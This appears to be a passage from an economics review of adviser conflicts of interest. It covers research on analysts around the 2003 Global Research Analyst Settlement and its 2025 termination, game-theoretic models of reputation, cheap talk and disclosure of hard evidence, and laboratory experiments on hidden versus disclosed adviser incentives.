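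*Securities Research*, a 2012 review by the US Government Accountability Office, concluded that most studies associated the reforms with better recommendations. This finding is consistent with the decline in informativeness only if "better" means less biased. An analyst who rated every company "hold" would show no favouritism, but investors would learn nothing from the ratings.

A study by Stephannie Larocque, Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller helps separate the effects of the reforms, because the settlement bound only twelve banks, whereas Rule 2711 and similar rules applied to the whole industry. They compared each recommendation from 1998 to 2009 with the median for the same share (Larocque 2017, *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*). Before the settlement, analysts at the twelve banks and at other large banks favoured companies that had banking relationships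 with their employers. Afterwards, this favouritism fell by up to 81% at the twelve banks and had disappeared there by the end of the period, but it remained strong at the other large banks.

The remaining bias at the twelve banks came from analysts hired before the settlement, and their replacements showed none. At the other banks, old and new analysts were equally inclined to favour clients. Larocque and her co-authors conclude that the industry-wide rules did little and that the settlement worked by making biased research more costly for the banks it covered. They can't say how much of the effect came from separating research from banking and how much from the fines and publicity.

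Larocque and her co-authors' result conflicts with Kadan and colleagues' finding that affiliation no longer made a favourable rating more likely after the reforms. This may be partly because Larocque and her co-authors counted relationships based on debt issues and merger advice, while most earlier studies looked mainly at share issues.

In the theory, disclosure helps because investors can interpret a "buy" correctly, even though an analyst whose conflict is public still wants a higher valuation and may still say "buy" too often. The bias at the other banks therefore does not show that disclosure failed. To test whether disclosure helped, we need to know whether investors used the information.

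Chen and Chen (2013), in *Brokers’ Stock Ratings Distributions and the Returns from their Stock Recommendations*, collected figures that 50 large brokers published between 2003 and 2011, including the percentage of each broker's "buy"-rated companies that were banking clients. When that percentage was higher, the broker's upgrades to "buy" were less profitable and its earnings forecasts less accurate. The percentage was therefore a useful measure of bias, but investors did not make full use of it.

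Analysts have since made finer distinctions within the three categories by naming some of their "buy" shares "top picks". Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues (2024), in *Are Analyst “Top Picks” Informative?*, found that a portfolio of these shares beat its benchmark by 17.6% a year. An earlier version of the study covered 3,563 top picks from 113 brokerages between 1999 and 2016, and found that banking clients' shares were more likely to receive the label. Individuals and institutions both traded on top picks, but only institutions seemed able to tell which were better. The gap that Malmendier and Shanthikumar had found between sophisticated and other investors persisted after the reforms.

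### The end of the settlement

On 5 December 2025, the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions. The court approved the change. The banks had asked for it partly because a newer rule covered the same conflicts, according to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). That rule is the 2015 Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the NASD's successor.

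Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, warned in the *Wall Street Journal* that analysts could become corrupt again. He was especially concerned about losing the requirement that a chaperone monitor all communication between analysts and bankers. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied in *Time to Move On* (January 2026) that Rule 2241 still bars bankers from reviewing draft research or influencing analysts' pay, and that it applies to more than 250 firms the settlement never covered. He also cited a case in which analysts at several firms had improperly sought banking business from a planned share offering. FINRA punished the firms in 2014 under its own rules, whether or not the settlement covered them. The case shows that FINRA could act without the settlement, but neither set of rules had prevented the misconduct.

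The results of Larocque and her co-authors partly support Levitt, since the bias disappeared only at the banks bound by the settlement. But their data end in 2009, six years before Rule 2241, so the results can't show whether that rule would have worked as well. If the change at the twelve banks came from hiring and training, as the researchers suggest, it may outlast the restrictions.

Some lawyers want to go further. Steven Lofchie argues in *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement* that the remaining rules discourage banks from producing research and that regulators should loosen the limits on analysts' pay. Cook also notes that fewer analysts now cover smaller companies. In the model, a rational investor is better off with a suspect report than with none, but the credulous investor described above is not if a large enough share of analysts is misaligned.

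The rules on disclosure may change too. In *Form Meets Function* (2025), SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, proposed replacing some specific disclosures with a standard notice that a firm "may have business relationships" with a company it covers. Firms would add details when they judged a conflict material. SIFMA argues that firms now spend money disclosing conflicts that the analyst doesn't know about. The theory supports this argument, because a conflict can't bias an analyst who is unaware of it, and disclosing it could lead investors to discount an honest report.

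But a notice that appears in every report can't help investors tell one analyst from another. When the SEC reviewed the analyst rules, it noted that NYSE rules before the reforms had allowed similar wording about share ownership, such as that the firm "may own" options in the company. Where the notice replaced specific information, investors would again know only how common conflicts are. In October 2026, FINRA still listed streamlining its research rules as a priority and was gathering opinions on how to do it.

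## An adviser who will be consulted again

The 2003 settlement made banks publish their analysts' past ratings. An investor who looks them up can use each report first as evidence about the state and then, once the state is known, as evidence about the analyst's bias. An adviser who expects to be consulted again therefore has to consider what a report will later suggest about their bias, as well as what action it will produce now.

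### An enemy who waits

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a decision maker who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the opposite of what is best for the decision maker. The adviser knows the state exactly and the decision maker observes it after acting, so a single lie exposes an enemy. The enemy's best plan is to build trust with accurate reports and then exploit it once, when lying benefits the enemy most.

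An example with two decisions is enough to show the calculation. In each decision, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The decision maker chooses an action between 0 and 1 and loses the squared difference between the action and the state. The best action equals the probability that the state is 1. Without information, the best action is 1/2 and the expected loss is 0.25. The enemy gains whatever the decision maker loses. The decision maker initially believes that the adviser is a friend with probability 0.8.

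Suppose the decision maker expects even an enemy to tell the truth the first time. An enemy who lies in the first report causes an error of 1 and gains 1, but the decision maker then ignores the second report and chooses 1/2, so the enemy gains only 0.25 from the second decision. An enemy who waits until the second report to lie gains nothing from the first decision, but causes an error of 0.8 in the second and gains 0.64. Waiting is better for the enemy if the second decision is more than about 2.6 times as important as the first.

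If the second decision is sufficiently more important than the first, every enemy tells the truth at first, so the decision maker learns nothing about the adviser from an accurate first report. The belief that the adviser is a friend stays at 0.8. If the two decisions are equally important, about 83% of enemies lie in the first report, and an accurate one raises that belief to 0.96. A good record is convincing only if it includes occasions when an enemy would have had a reason to lie.

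### Mistakes as cover

Financial advisers often make honest mistakes. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Bénabou and Laroque (1992) extended Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information and found that an opportunist can then manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out. In one version, the adviser is a financial journalist who is either compulsively honest or willing to mislead the market and trade against it.

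Suppose the journalist's information is right 90% of the time, and readers believe with probability 0.8 that the journalist is honest. A manipulator who reverses one report in four is right 70% of the time. One wrong report lowers the readers' belief to 0.57, whereas in Sobel's model it would fall to zero. Five accurate reports in a row then raise it back above 0.8.

A manipulative journalist has the most reason to protect their reputation when readers are unsure of the journalist's type. If readers are already almost sure, one more report hardly changes their minds, so the journalist gains little from honesty.

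*Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) examines an adviser who wants the same action whatever the state. In its example, a health agency always wants the public to take precautions, but the public wants to take them only when the risk is high. The public thinks the agency may be a type that gives false warnings only at some low, fixed rate, and a strategic agency can exploit this belief. In the equilibrium that is best for the agency, it always warns when its reputation is very high. At lower reputations it sometimes admits that the risk is low, but its reputation still tends to decline.

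If the agency is very patient, its rate of false warnings at almost every reputation is close to the highest that the public will tolerate. The proof assumes that the agency lies more when its reputation is better, which was true in nearly all the computations for patient agencies. If the risk is high 30% of the time, the highest tolerable rate is a false warning in 43% of low-risk periods, so a warning is right only half the time. The public follows the advice and makes the right choice 70% of the time, which is no better than if it had never taken precautions. People can therefore trust an adviser for a long time while gaining almost nothing from the advice.

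### An honest adviser who lies to look honest

The models of Sobel and of Bénabou and Laroque assume that the good adviser always tells the truth. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) lets the good adviser choose what to say, as the misaligned adviser does. The good adviser shares the decision maker's preferences and cares about reputation only because a trusted adviser has more influence on later decisions. The misaligned adviser always wants the highest possible action.

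Morris's main example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. A policy maker who hears this will think it more likely that the social scientist is racist, and will discount their advice on other questions. The social scientist may therefore recommend affirmative action after all.

In this numerical example, the state is still 0 or 1 with equal probability. The adviser is aligned with probability 1/2, and an aligned adviser's signal is right 90% of the time. A misaligned adviser always says 1. Suppose first that aligned advisers report their signals truthfully.

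A report of 0 can come only from an aligned adviser, so the decision maker becomes certain that the adviser is aligned and chooses 0.1. A report of 1 comes from a misaligned adviser two times out of three, so the belief that the adviser is aligned falls to 1/3. The probability that the state is 1 is then 0.63, although an aligned adviser who says 1 is right 90% of the time.

After the decision, everyone learns the true state. The belief that the adviser is aligned recovers to 0.47 if the report of 1 was right and falls to 0.09 if it was wrong. Even a correct report of 1 leaves the adviser's reputation below the initial 0.5, because misaligned advisers report 1 every time the state is 1, while aligned advisers do so only nine times in ten.

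If an aligned adviser's signal is 1, saying 0 would lead the decision maker to choose 0.1 instead of 0.63, which raises the expected loss on this decision from 0.161 to 0.730. It would also give the adviser a perfect reputation for the next decision, which is the last one in this example. The aligned adviser will tell the truth then, and the expected loss will be 0.090 with a perfect reputation, compared with 0.132 after a report of 1. The lie increases the expected loss by 0.569 now and reduces it by 0.042 later, so it is worthwhile if the later decision is at least about 14 times as important as the present one.

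An adviser might well face such a choice, for example when giving a minor opinion shortly before a major decision. But lying also does less harm as more aligned advisers do it, because the decision maker then gives their advice less weight. The table shows this effect when only some aligned advisers report a 1 after seeing one.

| Share who report a signal of 1 truthfully | Action after "0" | Action after "1" | Present cost of saying 0 | Later gain from saying 0 | Importance of the later decision at which lying pays |
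|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.569 | 0.042 | 13.7 times |
| Half | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.182 | 0.056 | 3.3 times |
| A quarter | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 1.3 times |
| A tenth | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.032 | 0.074 | 0.4 times |

If the later decision is 20 times as important, an aligned adviser prefers to lie in every row, so no row can be an equilibrium. Aligned advisers would then all say 0 whatever they had seen. The decision maker would learn nothing about the state from either report and would choose 1/2. A misaligned adviser would no longer gain anything by saying 1, and would also say 0 to protect its reputation, so the report would not reveal the adviser's type either. Morris proves more generally that if the future is important enough to the aligned adviser, the first report conveys no information in any equilibrium.

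The table also shows that an aligned adviser's best report depends on what the decision maker expects. If the later decision is five times as important, truthful reporting is an equilibrium. But if the decision maker believes that half of aligned advisers hide a signal of 1, each of them is better off hiding it.

If an adviser will be consulted on a long series of later decisions rather than a single important one, telling the truth would gradually earn a good reputation anyway, and lying would only speed this up. Morris finds that a longer relationship can make advice either more or less informative. In one infinitely repeated example, no informative equilibrium exists even when the aligned adviser is extremely patient and the misaligned one extremely impatient.

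### Is the record worth keeping?

Morris identifies three effects, any of which can dominate, when the decision maker can learn about the adviser from the first report. Misaligned advisers may lie less, and the decision maker can judge the second report better, but aligned advisers may start to lie.

In the numerical example, a misaligned adviser always says 1 unless the later decision matters at least 1.4 times as much to them as the present one. If it matters about four times as much, they report a 0 signal truthfully half the time. A report of 0 is then weaker evidence that an adviser is aligned, so an aligned adviser has less to gain from falsely reporting 0. An aligned adviser would then lie only if the later decision mattered about 31 times as much as the present one, instead of 14 times.

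The next table compares the decision maker's expected losses with those under disclosure. Under disclosure, the expected loss is 0.09 with an aligned adviser and 0.25 with a misaligned one, the same as with no advice.

| Situation | Loss on the first decision | Loss on the second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bias disclosed | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Bias hidden, no record kept | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Bias hidden, misaligned advisers always say 1 | 0.197 | 0.184 |
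| Bias hidden, misaligned advisers report half of their 0 signals | 0.154 | 0.194 |
| Bias hidden, aligned advisers care too much about the future | 0.250 | 0.197 |

In the last row, the decision maker would do better to destroy the record, because the adviser's fear of a bad reputation reduces the information available for the first decision without revealing anything about the adviser.

The decision maker's loss is lower with disclosure everywhere except on the first decision in the fourth row. That exception arises because a misaligned adviser whose bias is public has no reputation to protect, and so no reason to be honest even some of the time. Hiding the bias is better overall in that row if the first decision is at least one and a half times as important to the decision maker as the second.

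### Which reports look suspicious

The aligned adviser's problem arises because the decision maker knows which way a misaligned adviser would lean. In Sobel's model, however, an enemy favours neither message and wants to say 1 when the state is 0 and 0 when it is 1. Honest advice therefore never makes an adviser look like an enemy, and Morris points out that the good adviser would be willing to tell the truth even if the model did not assume honesty.

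The same is true if misaligned advisers are equally likely to lean in either direction. Suppose half of all advisers are aligned, a quarter always say 1 and a quarter always say 0. Either report leaves the belief that the adviser is aligned at 1/2. It then rises to 0.64 if the report proves right and falls to 0.17 if it proves wrong, so an aligned adviser helps both the decision maker and their own reputation by telling the truth. Uncertainty about the direction of the bias helped the doctors' patients because opposite biases cancelled, and it helps here because neither report by itself suggests that the adviser is biased. Morris warns that this result depends on having only two signals. With more, advisers would tend to avoid extreme reports and cluster in the middle.

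If investors suspect a bias against a company, aligned advisers may exaggerate in its favour. In *Advisors and Asset Prices*, Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong model the valuation of technology shares, where advisers may be "tech-savvies" or "old-fogies". The tech-savvies mean well but inflate their forecasts to show that they aren't old-fogies, because investors who know an adviser's type can use later advice better. Sophisticated investors allow for the inflation but naive ones believe the forecasts, which can cause a price bubble. Some of the optimism of the late 1990s could therefore have come from analysts with no banking conflict, and removing such conflicts would not have changed their motive to inflate forecasts.

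Morris's result also requires the adviser to have imperfect information. If the adviser always knew the state, the decision maker could treat any false report as proof of bias, and advisers of both types would tell the truth if they cared enough about the future. The same would happen if advisers could later prove what signal they had seen. In many real cases, though, advice rests on an expert's judgement, which nobody can check in this way.

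### Lies that help

A decision maker may also want to know how competent the adviser is. *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2019) studies a politician who is unsure of an adviser's ability and bias, and who can replace the adviser after the first report. If both aligned and misaligned advisers tell the truth, the politician learns about their ability but not their bias, so some lying can be useful, depending on who does it.

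Suppose half of all advisers are aligned and, independently, half are skilled. Skilled advisers' signals are right 90% of the time, and the others' are right 60% of the time. The politician keeps an adviser whose first report proves right and otherwise hires a new one at random.

| First reports | Accurate first reports | Next adviser is aligned | Next adviser is aligned and skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
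| Everyone tells the truth | 75% | 50% | 28.8% |
| Misaligned advisers hide half of their 0 signals | 69% | 53% | 30.3% |
| Aligned advisers hide half of their 1 signals | 69% | 47% | 25.3% |

Pavesi and Scotti prove that lying improves the choice of the next adviser only if misaligned advisers lie more than aligned ones. Misaligned advisers who lie make more mistakes and lose their jobs more often, but when aligned advisers lie to look aligned, the politician dismisses some of the best ones. Lying makes the first decision worse in either case, so a politician prefers some lying only if later decisions matter enough.

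Their model also weakens Morris's conclusion. When ability is uncertain and the adviser wants to keep the job, an accurate report benefits the adviser whatever it recommends, and truthful equilibria exist if the adviser cares enough about the future. Equilibria with useful lies exist only when advisers care moderately about their careers. Making advisers care more about their careers can therefore replace useful lies with honesty and leave the politician with worse advisers later.

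### When the adviser must pay to be informed

Morris gives both types of adviser equally accurate signals, but analysts have to work for their information. Meng added a first stage to Morris's model in which the analyst chooses how much effort to put into getting better signals. The investor can't observe this effort.

Both types of analyst want accurate signals if accuracy improves their reputation, but only the aligned analyst also cares whether the investor decides well. In equilibrium, the aligned analyst therefore acquires more information, and accuracy becomes evidence that an analyst is aligned.

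Suppose aligned analysts are right 95% of the time and misaligned ones 80%, both types are equally common, and both report truthfully. A correct report raises the decision maker's belief that the analyst is aligned from 0.50 to 0.54, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.20, whether or not the report was favourable. An aligned analyst with a favourable signal therefore expects a reputation of 0.53 from reporting it and 0.22 from hiding it. Meng shows that both types tell the truth in the first period when they care enough about the future, whereas under Morris's assumptions communication breaks down in that case.

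The result depends on the misaligned adviser also caring about reputation. Meng cites a 2011 model by Xu in which the misaligned adviser always gives a high report. An aligned adviser can then build a reputation only by giving low reports, and behaves as Morris predicts, even though the adviser chooses how much information to gather.

In Meng's model too, investors don't always benefit when analysts care more about the future. When analysts care little about it, misaligned ones always give high reports, and investors rely more on the second report than on the first because by then they have learned something about the analyst. Caring more about the future then makes accurate signals more valuable to an aligned analyst, who gathers more information. When analysts already care a lot about the future, both types are truthful at first but only the aligned type is truthful at the end, so investors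 rely more on the first report. Caring even more about the future then makes accurate signals less valuable to the aligned analyst, who gathers less information. That analyst's reports are still honest, but investors learn less from them.

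## An adviser who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it

Economists use the term hard evidence for information that an adviser can withhold but not falsify. Much professional advice rests on documents such as audited accounts, which anyone can check, unlike an analyst's private judgement. An adviser who alters these documents risks severe punishment, but can still keep quiet about them.

Suppose the doctors, who lean upward or downward by b, now have a laboratory test that measures the patient's need, θ. A doctor can show the patient the result or say nothing, but can't change the result.

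### Silence when the patient knows the bias

Suppose the patient knows that the doctor has the test result and leans upward by 0.1. If the doctor shows it, the patient chooses θ, which is 0.1 less than the doctor wants. If the doctor says nothing, the patient chooses some action y. The doctor prefers silence when y is between θ and θ + 0.2.

A trusting patient would respond to silence with 0.5. The doctor would then hide results between 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.4. A patient who worked this out would respond with 0.4, so the doctor would hide results between 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3. The response would fall to 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05, and continue towards zero. In equilibrium, the patient treats silence as the lowest possible result, and the doctor gains nothing by hiding any higher result. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument, known as unraveling,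 in 1981.

The patient's expected loss is zero, however large the bias. An adviser with a known bias of 0.3 reveals everything when the advice is hard evidence, but would convey nothing through cheap talk.

The patient doesn't need to know the size of the bias either, only its direction. Mezzetti (2020), in *Manipulative Disclosure*, lets the adviser report any interval that contains the true state, and proves that a decision maker who knows the direction of the bias still learns the true state. A decision maker who hears "between 0.4 and 0.6" from an adviser biased upward assumes 0.4. The customer in the computer shop, who knew that commissions pushed the advice upward but not by how much, would lose nothing if the salespeople had hard evidence and the customer knew they had it.

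This reasoning works only if there is a worst case for the decision maker to assume. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, show that if the state has no lower limit, an adviser who always leans upward never reveals everything.

### Two explanations for a vague report

If the patient doesn't know which way the doctor leans, the patient has no obvious worst case to assume. Suppose biases of +0.1 and −0.1 are equally likely. An upward-leaning doctor with a result of 0.4 and a downward-leaning doctor with a result of 0.6 can both truthfully say "between 0.4 and 0.6". If only these two doctors say this, the patient's best response is 0.5, which is what both doctors want.

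Mezzetti proves that some advisers get exactly the action they want in every equilibrium if the bias can take any value in a range that extends in both directions from zero. After a vague report, the decision maker must choose an action inside the reported interval. That action is always ideal for some advisers who have seen a state in the interval, and all of them can make the same report. Full disclosure is therefore never an equilibrium. The advisers who gain nothing are those with no bias and those who see an extreme state and want an even more extreme action.

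How much the other advisers gain depends on the balance of biases. Suppose the state has no limits and the bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.1 and +0.1. Every adviser can get their own ideal action, and the decision maker's expected loss is 0.0033. If the range of biases extends from −0.1 to +0.2 instead, the decision maker becomes more suspicious of upward pressure. Advisers with a downward bias still get their ideal action, as do those with an upward bias of up to 0.027. Advisers with larger upward biases raise the action by only 0.027. The decision maker's expected loss falls to 0.0015, even though advisers are more biased on average.

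The published version of *Manipulative Disclosure* (2025) states the pattern more generally. All advisers on the side with less weight and some on the other side manipulate the decision maker fully, and the rest do so partially.

Doctors without evidence could also get their ideal action over most of the range when the two directions were equally likely. Mezzetti notes that when the biases are balanced and the state has no limits, cheap talk alone can produce the same outcome as hard evidence. If the adviser's bias becomes public, however, a cheap-talk adviser gives coarser advice, while an adviser with hard evidence has to reveal all of it. Disclosing the bias therefore helps the decision maker in the hard-evidence case, as long as the adviser certainly has the evidence.

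### An adviser who may have nothing to show

In 2007, the US attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, told senators 64 times in a four-hour hearing that he could not recall the answer. Hummel and colleagues use the hearing to introduce a second kind of doubt, about whether the adviser knows anything at all. In their simplest example, a seller tests a product's quality and the test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller shows a good result but hides a bad one, and the buyer can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive test. The buyer therefore overvalues the product when the seller hides a bad result, and some information always stays hidden.

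Li and Liu combine this doubt with an unknown direction of bias. In their model, the doctor has the test result with probability q. Otherwise, the doctor knows no more than the patient and cannot prove it. A doctor who has the result must either show it exactly or say nothing. The bias is +b or −b, where b is at most 1/4. Li and Liu marked their 2022 draft as preliminary, but the case with equally likely states and even odds is short enough to check by hand.

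When the direction of the bias is hidden, the patient responds to silence with 1/2. An upward-leaning doctor then hides results between 1/2 − 2b and 1/2, and a downward-leaning doctor hides results between 1/2 and 1/2 + 2b. The hidden results average 1/2. That is also the average when the doctor knows nothing, so the patient's response is correct. The patient's expected loss is

(1 − q)/12 + (8/3)qb³.

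The first term is the loss from doctors who have no results to show, which no disclosure rule can reduce. The second is the loss from hidden results.

Now suppose the patient knows that the doctor leans upward. Silence means that the doctor either has no result or is hiding a fairly low one, so the response y is below 1/2. It is too low for patients whose doctor knows nothing and too high for patients whose doctor is hiding a result. Under squared error, the two must balance:

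(1 − q)(1/2 − y) = q · 2b · b.

On the right-hand side, 2b is the length of the range of results that the doctor hides, and b is the average distance from y to those results. The solution is y = 1/2 − 2qb²/(1 − q), as long as this is at least 2b. If the bias is larger, the doctor hides every result below y, and y = √(1 − q)/(1 + √(1 − q)). The case of a doctor who leans downward is the mirror image.

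The table gives the patient's expected losses for two biases and two values of q. With an uninformed doctor whose bias is hidden, the loss is always 0.0833.

| b | q | Response to silence, upward bias disclosed | Informed doctor, hidden | Informed doctor, disclosed | Uninformed doctor, disclosed | Average, hidden | Average, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0837 | 0.0430 | 0.0432 |
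| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.1157 | 0.0107 | 0.0140 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.0213 | 0.0213 | 0.0897 | 0.0523 | 0.0555 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.0213 | 0.0046 | 0.1508 | 0.0275 | 0.0192 |

In the first three rows, disclosing the bias doesn't make informed doctors reveal more. They hide a range of results of length 2b either way, and disclosure only moves that range. An upward-leaning doctor with b = 0.1 and q = 0.9 hides results from 0.3 to 0.5 when the bias is hidden and from 0.12 to 0.32 when it is public. But the patient then responds to every silence as if the doctor might be hiding a low result, even when the doctor has nothing to show. That mistake raises the average loss by 4q²b⁴/(1 − q).

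In the last row, the doctor wants to hide a range of length 0.4, but only 0.24 is available below the patient's response. An informed doctor therefore reveals much more than before, and the loss with that doctor falls from 0.0213 to 0.0046. The loss with an uninformed doctor nearly doubles, from 0.0833 to 0.1508. Disclosure is still clearly better because nine doctors in ten are informed.

Li and Liu conclude that disclosure hurts the decision maker when the bias is small and the adviser is unlikely to be informed. For even odds, the largest bias at which it hurts is 0.227 if q = 0.5, 0.166 if q = 0.9 and 0.090 if q = 0.99. This maximum falls to zero as q approaches 1.

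The harm, however, can be larger when the adviser is usually informed. At b = 0.1, disclosure raises the loss by less than half a percent if q = 0.5 but by 30% if q = 0.9. The patient draws a stronger conclusion from silence when most doctors have a result, so the mistake is worse when the doctor has none. The harm is greatest when b is about 0.146 and q is about 0.83, where disclosure raises the loss from 0.0212 to 0.0286.

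Disclosing the bias also hurts uninformed doctors. With b = 0.1 and q = 0.9, disclosure leaves an informed doctor's expected loss at 0.0087 but raises an uninformed doctor's from 0.0933 to 0.1617. An honest doctor whose bias is disclosed by law still cannot show that they have nothing to hide. Li and Liu find that advisers prefer not to disclose their bias.

Hiding the bias helps here for a different reason than in Li and Madarász, where cheap-talk advisers communicate more precisely when opposite biases cancel. In this example with hard evidence, secrecy never makes informed doctors reveal more and sometimes lets them reveal less. It helps only because the patient interprets silence more neutrally. A regulator considering disclosure of bias would therefore need to consider how often advisers have nothing to report, as well as how their biases are distributed.

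### Uneven odds and biases in the same direction

Uneven odds reduce the advantage of hiding the bias less than they did with cheap talk. If a share p of doctors lean upward and the bias is small enough for the first formula for y to apply, the advantage of hiding it is 4p(1 − p) times what it is at even odds. At odds of three to one, three quarters of the advantage remains, compared with about half in the cheap-talk example at b = 0.1. At nine to one, a little over a third remains.

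Secrecy can help even when every adviser leans the same way, as Li and Liu point out. Suppose the salespeople in the shop have biases of 0.1 or 0.2 with equal probability, and half of them have evidence about the customer's needs. If the biases are public, the customer responds to silence with 0.48 when the salesperson's bias is 0.1 and 0.42 when it is 0.2. If the biases are hidden, the response is 0.45 to both. Informed salespeople again hide just as much under either rule. The average distance of the responses from 1/2 is also the same, but the spread between 0.48 and 0.42 raises the expected squared error. The expected loss is 0.0494 with disclosure and 0.0489 without it. If all the salespeople had evidence, the expected loss would be zero under both rules.

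### When evidence is costly to show or to hide

So far the doctor has been able to show the result for free. In practice, a company that discloses evidence may have to pay lawyers to prepare documents, or reveal trade secrets along with the facts. Hiding evidence can also be expensive. In January 2015, American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) study how such costs affect several advisers who each have their own evidence. Most of their analysis assumes known biases, but they also sketch a version in which only the adviser knows the direction of the bias.

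The decision maker judges how likely a claim is to be true. One kind of adviser wants that probability to be as high as possible, and the other wants it as low as possible. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, the situation is otherwise symmetric, and the decision maker assigns a probability of 0.5 when the adviser shows nothing. If showing evidence is as bad for the adviser as an unfavorable shift of 0.1 in the probability, the first kind shows only evidence that would raise it above 0.6, and the second shows only evidence that would lower it below 0.4. Neither kind shows evidence that would put the probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

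Now suppose there is an even chance that the decision maker will learn the truth from another source. If an adviser of the first kind has evidence that points to 0.6 and stays silent, the adviser expects the final probability to average 0.55. Half the time it stays at 0.5, and half the time the truth comes out, and the adviser sees a 0.6 chance that it is favourable. Showing the evidence would raise the average by only 0.05, which is less than the cost of showing it. The adviser now shows evidence only if it points above 0.7, and by the same reasoning the other kind shows it only if it points below 0.3.

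A second adviser has a similar effect to this outside source. When showing evidence is costly, each adviser reveals less if the other reveals more. Kartik and colleagues find that, when biases are known, adding a second adviser can leave the decision maker worse off, even if the two lean in opposite directions. With cheap talk, by contrast, a second fully informed adviser with the opposite known bias always helps.

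A penalty for withholding evidence reverses the effect, so an adviser reveals more when the truth may come out anyway. With a penalty of 0.1, the first kind of adviser shows any evidence that points above 0.4. That threshold falls to 0.3 if there is an even chance that the truth will come out. Each adviser then reveals more when the other does, and in the version with known biases, a second adviser always helps the decision maker. The incentives work the same way when the direction of each bias is private, because both kinds of adviser expect silence to hurt them more as other information arrives.

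## Laboratory tests of hidden and disclosed conflicts

The theory assumes that advisers and decision makers reason without mistakes and find the best equilibrium available. In a laboratory, researchers can set the adviser's incentives, choose who knows about them, and see what people actually do. These experiments have produced conflicting results about disclosure, partly because they used very different games.

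### Recommending one of two options

A salesperson in a computer shop would rather sell any of the laptops than see the customer leave. Chakraborty and Harbaugh study advisers like this, who want the decision maker to think well of every option, whatever the truth is. Such an adviser cannot say anything credible when there is only one option. But they prove that if there are at least two options and the decision maker knows the adviser's motives, some influential advice is always possible, because the adviser can raise the decision maker's opinion of one option by accepting a lower opinion of another.

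In their example, a news network knows how serious two scandals are. It wants its audience to take both seriously, but it cares four times as much about the first. Each scandal's seriousness is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, the network sends one of two messages. After one, the audience estimates the first scandal's seriousness at 0.56 and the second's at 0.26. After the other, its estimates are 0.44 and 0.74. Four times the first estimate plus the second is 2.5 in both cases, so the network has no reason to lie. The audience learns a lot about the second scandal but little about the first.

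This balance depends on the audience knowing the network's priorities. A network that cared only three times as much about the first scandal would send the second message whatever it knew.

Chung and Harbaugh (2019) tested a simpler version in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*. An adviser recommends one of two projects, A or B, to a client. Only the adviser knows which project is worth $10 to the client and which is worth nothing. The client can instead choose an alternative worth anything from $0 to $10, and only the client knows its exact value. The adviser earns nothing if the client chooses the alternative.

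Suppose the adviser earns $8 if the client chooses project A and $6 if the client chooses project B, and the client knows this. If the client believed every recommendation, the adviser would always recommend A. In equilibrium, the adviser recommends A whenever it is better and also in a third of the cases where B is better. A recommendation of A is then right 75% of the time, so the client follows it only if the alternative to both projects is worth less than $7.50. A recommendation of B is always right, so the client always follows it. Because the client sometimes rejects A, the adviser expects to earn $6 from either recommendation and gains nothing by lying more often.

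Now suppose that half of all advisers earn $8 from either project, half earn $10 from A and $5 from B, and the client can't tell which kind they have. If the biased advisers always recommend A and the unbiased ones are honest, a recommendation of A is right two times out of three and a recommendation of B is always right. An unbiased adviser who knows that A is better then has a reason to recommend B. Morris's aligned advisers faced a similar temptation because they wanted to protect their influence on later decisions, but this adviser could lose the client immediately.

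If unbiased advisers give in to the temptation half the time, advice to choose A is right 60% of the time and advice to choose B 67%, so the advisers who are still honest are tempted to lie too. If no adviser minds lying, more of them do so until the biased ones always say A, the unbiased ones always say B, and the client learns nothing about which option is right.

### What the advisers and clients did

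Chung and Harbaugh recruited 80 students at Indiana University's business school in 2011. Half played advisers and half clients. They played ten rounds of each of four versions of the game, with a different partner in every round of a version. Besides a $5 fee for showing up, advisers earned $22.02 on average and clients $27.78. The table covers the last five rounds of each version. A "false A" means the adviser recommended A when B was better.

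| Version | False A | False B | Clients who followed A | Clients who followed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay, client knows | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| $10 for A and $5 for B, client knows | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Pay hidden, biased advisers | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| Pay hidden, unbiased advisers | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |
| Equal pay, but B worth at most $5 to the client | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

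Clients whose advisers earned the same from either project chose one of the two projects 79% of the time, compared with the 50% that theory predicts without any advice. When clients knew that A paid the adviser more, they discounted a recommendation of A but didn't ignore it. If A paid $10 and the other project paid $5, a purely selfish adviser would always recommend A, so the useful information came from advisers who disliked lying. Of the 40 advisers, eight lied in fewer than a fifth of the cases where lying would have earned them more, and seven lied in at least four fifths.

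Hiding the pay had the predicted effect on both kinds of adviser. Biased advisers falsely recommended A more often, and unbiased advisers falsely recommended B about half the time. The unbiased advisers took several rounds to discover that doing so helped them.

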